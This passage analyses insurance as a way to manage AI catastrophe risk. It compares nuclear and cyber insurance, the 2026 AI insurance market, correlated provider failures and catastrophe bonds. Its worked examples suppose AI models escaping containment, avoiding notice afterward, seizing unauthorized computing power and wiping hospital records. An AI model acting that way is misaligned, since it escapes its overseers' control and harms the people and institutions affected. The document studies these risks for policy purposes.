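After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor owners realized how much of their own property was uninsured. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which accredits operator training, organizes inspections by people from other plants and collects incident reports. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, backs INPO, and plants that do well receive discounts on their premiums. Trout and colleagues report that partial meltdowns and other serious incidents then declined sharply. But the Nuclear Regulatory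 Commission tightened its rules in the same period, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of those rules from the effect of INPO and the insurer.

Nuclear insurers also estimated a rare risk surprisingly well. In 1981, researchers calculated from premiums that insurers were allowing for serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 government study, had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers had been much closer.

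Part of that success may have been caution, because a premium also covers an insurer's expenses, profit and margin for error. The pool was also pricing a small policy. After inflation, the most it will pay for one accident is not much more than in 1957, so we can learn little from its record about whether it could price the far larger losses above that limit.

#### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have mostly made money. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only about 32% of their premiums. Ransomware drove losses up sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the surge mainly on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers.

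An insurer can price a whole market correctly without knowing which of its customers are careless. According to Trout, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 paper that cyber insurers struggle to price an individual company's security. Premiums depend heavily on a company's size and industry, so a hospital that fixes software flaws within a day may pay about the same as a similar hospital that waits a year. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information after a breach, which protects the customer in court but keeps other companies from learning what went wrong.

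Cyber insurers eventually made many customers adopt multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after a password. Trout and colleagues think requiring it earlier could have reduced the surge in ransomware attacks, but insurers were competing too hard for customers to do so. Major insurers did not form a partnership to share data until 2021. Companies with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach.

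#### Why the records differ

| | Nuclear liability | Cyber | Catastrophes at frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 95 reactors | Many businesses of every size | A handful of companies |
| Insurers | One pool | Many competitors | No established market |
| Is cover compulsory? | Yes | Usually not | No |
| How insurers check | Engineers visit | Mostly questionnaires | No settled method |
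| Usual source of danger | Equipment and operators | Criminals who change tactics | Both the model and people who misuse it |
| Speed of technical change | Decades | Months to years | Months |

The biggest difference between nuclear and cyber insurance is probably that a reactor owner who ignores its insurer could lose a compulsory liability policy that it can't buy elsewhere and can't run without. A company that dislikes a cyber insurer's demands can choose another insurer or go without. Reactor owners also have a strong interest in listening to their insurer, since an accident could destroy their own plant.

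Like nuclear reactor owners, frontier AI developers are few and large enough to justify a staff of specialist inspectors. But AI risks, like cyber risks, change quickly, and an annual inspection could describe a model that the developer has already replaced. AI insurers would also lack the compulsory cover and licensing regulator that support nuclear insurance.

### The insurance market in 2026

Since January 2026, any American insurer that uses the industry's standard liability forms has been able to add an exclusion for generative AI. The exclusion applies to any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Suppose a hardware store's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. If the store's policy has the exclusion, the store would have to pay her itself. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI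 exclusions this year.

Insurers may have to pay for AI accidents under many older policies that never mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. As of March 2026, silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. It gives companies no reason to take care with AI, because their insurers never set a price for the AI risk. Many underwriters also seem too relaxed about the danger. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported mature oversight of its AI agents.

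A smaller group of insurers now sells affirmative policies, which name the AI risks they cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. CSIS puts the highest limits for one customer at $25 million to $50 million. Cover of that size is useful for a company whose AI sales agent offers customers a discount that doesn't exist, but it would pay for at most 0.01% of the $500 billion accident.

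#### Matching threats to policies

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this market. The researchers checked 55 threats, such as invented facts, stolen data and fake videos of executives, against 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. In 969 of the 1,430 combinations, the product or exclusion didn't address the threat or the researchers found too little public evidence to tell.

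| Position, where there was one | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent cover | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The affirmative share is an upper limit, because the researchers counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They did not read the signed contracts, which may contain exceptions. The table also counts products without measuring how much each would pay, so a $25 million policy counts as much as a $50 million one.

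Insurers don't seem to focus on the most frequent threats. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes after training. Yet seven insurance products cover drift, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Incident databases probably miss slow failures like drift, but the mismatch still suggests that insurers cover risks they can define and limit in a contract. Both are hard to do for a catastrophe, especially limiting the risk.

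### How much private insurers could pay

Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most $20 billion for one company. Trout and colleagues similarly expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain the private market without exceeding it, but expect almost no private cover for those above $50 billion.

Even a $20 billion policy looks optimistic. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost the entire insurance industry $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars and led insurers to withdraw terrorism cover. Such a policy would expose insurers to more than half that amount through one customer. OpenAI's reported cover is about $300 million, or 1.5% of $20 billion. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and he expects cover much above $500 million to be unavailable. The insurers suggested a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, whereas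 cyber policies typically cost 0.05–0.5%.

Plausible losses are much larger. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion in total damage. Lloyd's estimated in 2023 that a severe cyberattack could cost the American economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States exceeded $10 trillion, which gives some idea of what an engineered pandemic might cost.

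Suppose the law required the $50 billion developer from the running example to insure its liability. Suppose also that the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the $100 million precaution, and charges a premium equal to the expected payout.

| Required cover | Yearly premium without the precaution | Developer's total yearly saving from the precaution | Paid to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
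| None | $0 | $25 million | $50 billion |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $26 million | $52 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $35 million | $70 billion |
| $150 billion | $150 million | $100 million | $200 billion |

The precaution saves the developer money by lowering its premium and reducing its chance of losing its own $50 billion. With $20 billion of cover, these savings are worth $10 million and $25 million respectively. The precaution breaks even only with $150 billion of cover, more than seven times what Trout thought the market could supply. Even perfectly priced insurance would therefore not give this developer enough reason to take the precaution, because most of the damage would be above the policy's limit.

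An insurer could still refuse to cover a developer that skipped the precaution. If competitors offered the same policy without that condition, the developer would pay one of them an extra $10 million and save the $100 million. But if the law required cover and only one insurer sold it, the developer would have to comply or stop work, which is a large part of the appeal of a single insurer. This arrangement would also give a private company nearly as much power over AI development as a regulator has, and if the developers owned the company, they might not want it to use that power.

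### When one fault causes thousands of claims

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. An insurer covering 900 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million accident with an AI agent, expects nine claims a year, or $90 million. If the accidents are independent, annual claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 2,000 years.

Now suppose the companies rely equally on three models, and each model has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that hits all 300 of its users. The insurer still expects to pay $90 million a year on average. But it will receive no claims in about 97 years out of 100. In most of the other years, it will receive $3 billion in claims at once, which would bankrupt an insurer that had saved $200 million.

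This is roughly how companies use AI now, since most deployments run on models from three providers. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on these providers as the only new problem for insurers among their 55 threats. Insurers already know how to handle dishonest customers and poorly designed systems, but none of the 26 products covers a provider's failure across many policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon likewise thinks insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that affects many companies.

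The danger is reduced because many companies keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails, and because each provider offers several models that don't all fail in the same way. A backup helps with an outage, but it can't undo payments that a faulty agent has already sent.

Insurers mostly protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding losses that start with the model provider, which Trout and colleagues recommend for now. To apply such an exclusion, insurers need logs to determine whether the fault began in the provider's model or in the customer's settings. But the exclusion leaves the insurer with no financial stake in the provider's safety. For example, a shop's insurer might carefully check how the shop uses its agent but have no reason to care how the developer tests the model.

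### Pricing an event that has never happened

Insurers usually base prices on past claims, but there are none from an AI catastrophe. The main alternatives are expert surveys, engineering models, scenario exercises and catastrophe bonds.

#### Engineering models

Insurers already use physical models to estimate hurricane damage and maps of computer networks to see how an attack might spread. An engineer could estimate the chance of a catastrophe from an escaped AI model by dividing the accident into steps. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-10 chance that a model under test tries to escape, a 1-in-10 chance that containment then fails, and a 1-in-10 chance that nobody stops the model before it does catastrophic damage. Multiplying these chances gives the 1-in-1,000 chance in the running example.

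The method shows what a precaution is worth. Better containment might lower the second figure to 1 in 20, which would halve the total and justify halving the premium. Developers and outside evaluators could also test some of the steps directly. Trout and colleagues propose using such tests as a partial substitute for claims data, and suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests for dangers such as biological weapons.

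Errors in the steps multiply too. If each of the three figures could be three times too high or too low, the true yearly chance could be anything from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The steps may also be linked, since a model clever enough to break containment may be good at avoiding notice afterward. Treating the steps as independent would then make the accident look less likely than it is. The calculation also leaves out any route to disaster that the engineer didn't think of.

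#### Scenario exercises

The US government requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For example, the Treasury might describe a model that escapes and wipes the records of 200 hospitals over a weekend. Each insurer would check its policies and report what it would owe, and officials could add up the answers. They might discover that a few insurers covered most of the hospitals, or that insurers disagreed about whether their policies applied.

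COVID-19 gives some support for this approach. Trout reports that life insurers, which had long planned for pandemics, coped fairly well. Business interruption insurers suffered heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. Trout concludes that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they have recognized it, even with poor data. That seems fair for losses they have since experienced, but their profits can't show that they priced a catastrophe correctly if it hasn't happened or their policies exclude it.

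A scenario exercise estimates the damage a catastrophe would cause, not how likely it is. In the running example, it might help officials arrive at the $500 billion in damage but not the 1-in-1,000 chance. It also wouldn't reward the developer for taking the precaution unless insurers used the results to set the developer's premium.

#### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let investors take the place of an insurer. Investors put money in a trust, and the developer that wants cover pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the trust pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends. Because the money is already in the trust, it could pay for the damage even if the developer went bankrupt.

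Reti and Weil estimate the coupon on an AI bond with this formula:

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

The expected loss is the share of their money that investors lose in an average year. The risk multiple measures how much extra they want for taking the risk. It has been roughly 2 to 5 on ordinary catastrophe bonds. For AI, Reti and Weil assume a multiple of 4 to 6 and an expected loss of 2%, which gives a coupon of 10–14%.

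In the running example, $200 million breakouts happen once every 50 years on average, a yearly chance of about 2%. Suppose the developer issues a $200 million bond that pays out in full after such a breakout. Investors use a risk multiple of 4 and believe the $100 million precaution halves that chance.

| Per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that investors lose everything | 2% | 1% |
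| Expected loss | $4 million | $2 million |
| Extra return for taking the risk | $16 million | $8 million |
| Developer's total payment | $20 million | $10 million |

With the small bond, the precaution saves the developer $10 million a year, as much as it would save on the premium for a fairly priced $20 billion policy. The saving is this large because investors charge five times the expected loss, so each dollar cut from the expected loss saves the developer five. A bond covering only the $500 billion accident would have an expected loss of 0.1%. At the same multiple, it would cost the developer $1 million a year and the precaution would save only $500,000, though investors would probably want a higher multiple for such an obscure risk.

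A high price also makes the bond unattractive to the developer, which would pay $20 million a year to avoid an average of $4 million in damages. It would probably decline to issue the bond unless regulators required it, as Reti and Weil suggest they could. Investors would also need a way to tell that the precaution worked. Reti and Weil propose an independent safety index, like a credit rating, with higher coupons for developers that score badly. Building that index would require most of the inspections and tests that an insurer needs. Trout and colleagues therefore doubt that bonds can replace ordinary underwriting, and note that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

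The bond also needs a trigger, the event that makes it pay. A court award of damages would be accurate but could take years. A technical trigger, such as a model gaining unauthorized control of a certain amount of computing power, would release the money sooner but might miss a disaster that happened some other way. Investors could instead lose their money when AI damage across the industry passed a set level. That would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but one developer's carelessness would raise every developer's costs. Leung and colleagues think AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because nobody has found a trigger that closely matches insured losses.

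Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms rarely coincide with a stock market crash. An AI catastrophe probably would coincide with one, because frightened investors would sell their shares in AI companies. Reti and Weil suggest that buyers of AI catastrophe bonds could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also argue that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the bonds.

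### What would show that insurance reduces the risk

Insurers could collect premiums for decades and pay every claim promptly without preventing any catastrophes. Their profits wouldn't show whether they had priced the risk correctly, because even a badly underpriced policy against a 1-in-1,000 event makes money in almost every year.

Researchers could first check whether premiums reflect actual risk. A government laboratory could test several developers' containment systems without telling insurers the results. If premiums reflect risk, the developers with the weakest systems should already be paying more for the same cover. Nuclear ratings pass a similar test, but AI premiums based only on revenue and computing power would fail it.

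There would also need to be evidence that developers changed their behaviour because of the insurance. It would be good evidence if a developer tightened its containment or delayed a release after an insurer refused to renew its policy, especially if it had rejected its own staff's advice to do so. A law that made cover compulsory for some developers before others would also help to show the effect of insurance. If the first group improved their results on outside tests before the others did, insurance would be a likely cause, although with so few frontier developers, one unusual company could distort the comparison.

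A fall in reported incidents would be much weaker evidence that developers had become safer, because they might instead be recording fewer incidents on the advice of their insurers' lawyers. Outside testers could help determine which had happened by trying to get the models to escape from test environments. If reports fell by half but the models escaped as often as before, the insurers would have reduced reporting without reducing the danger.
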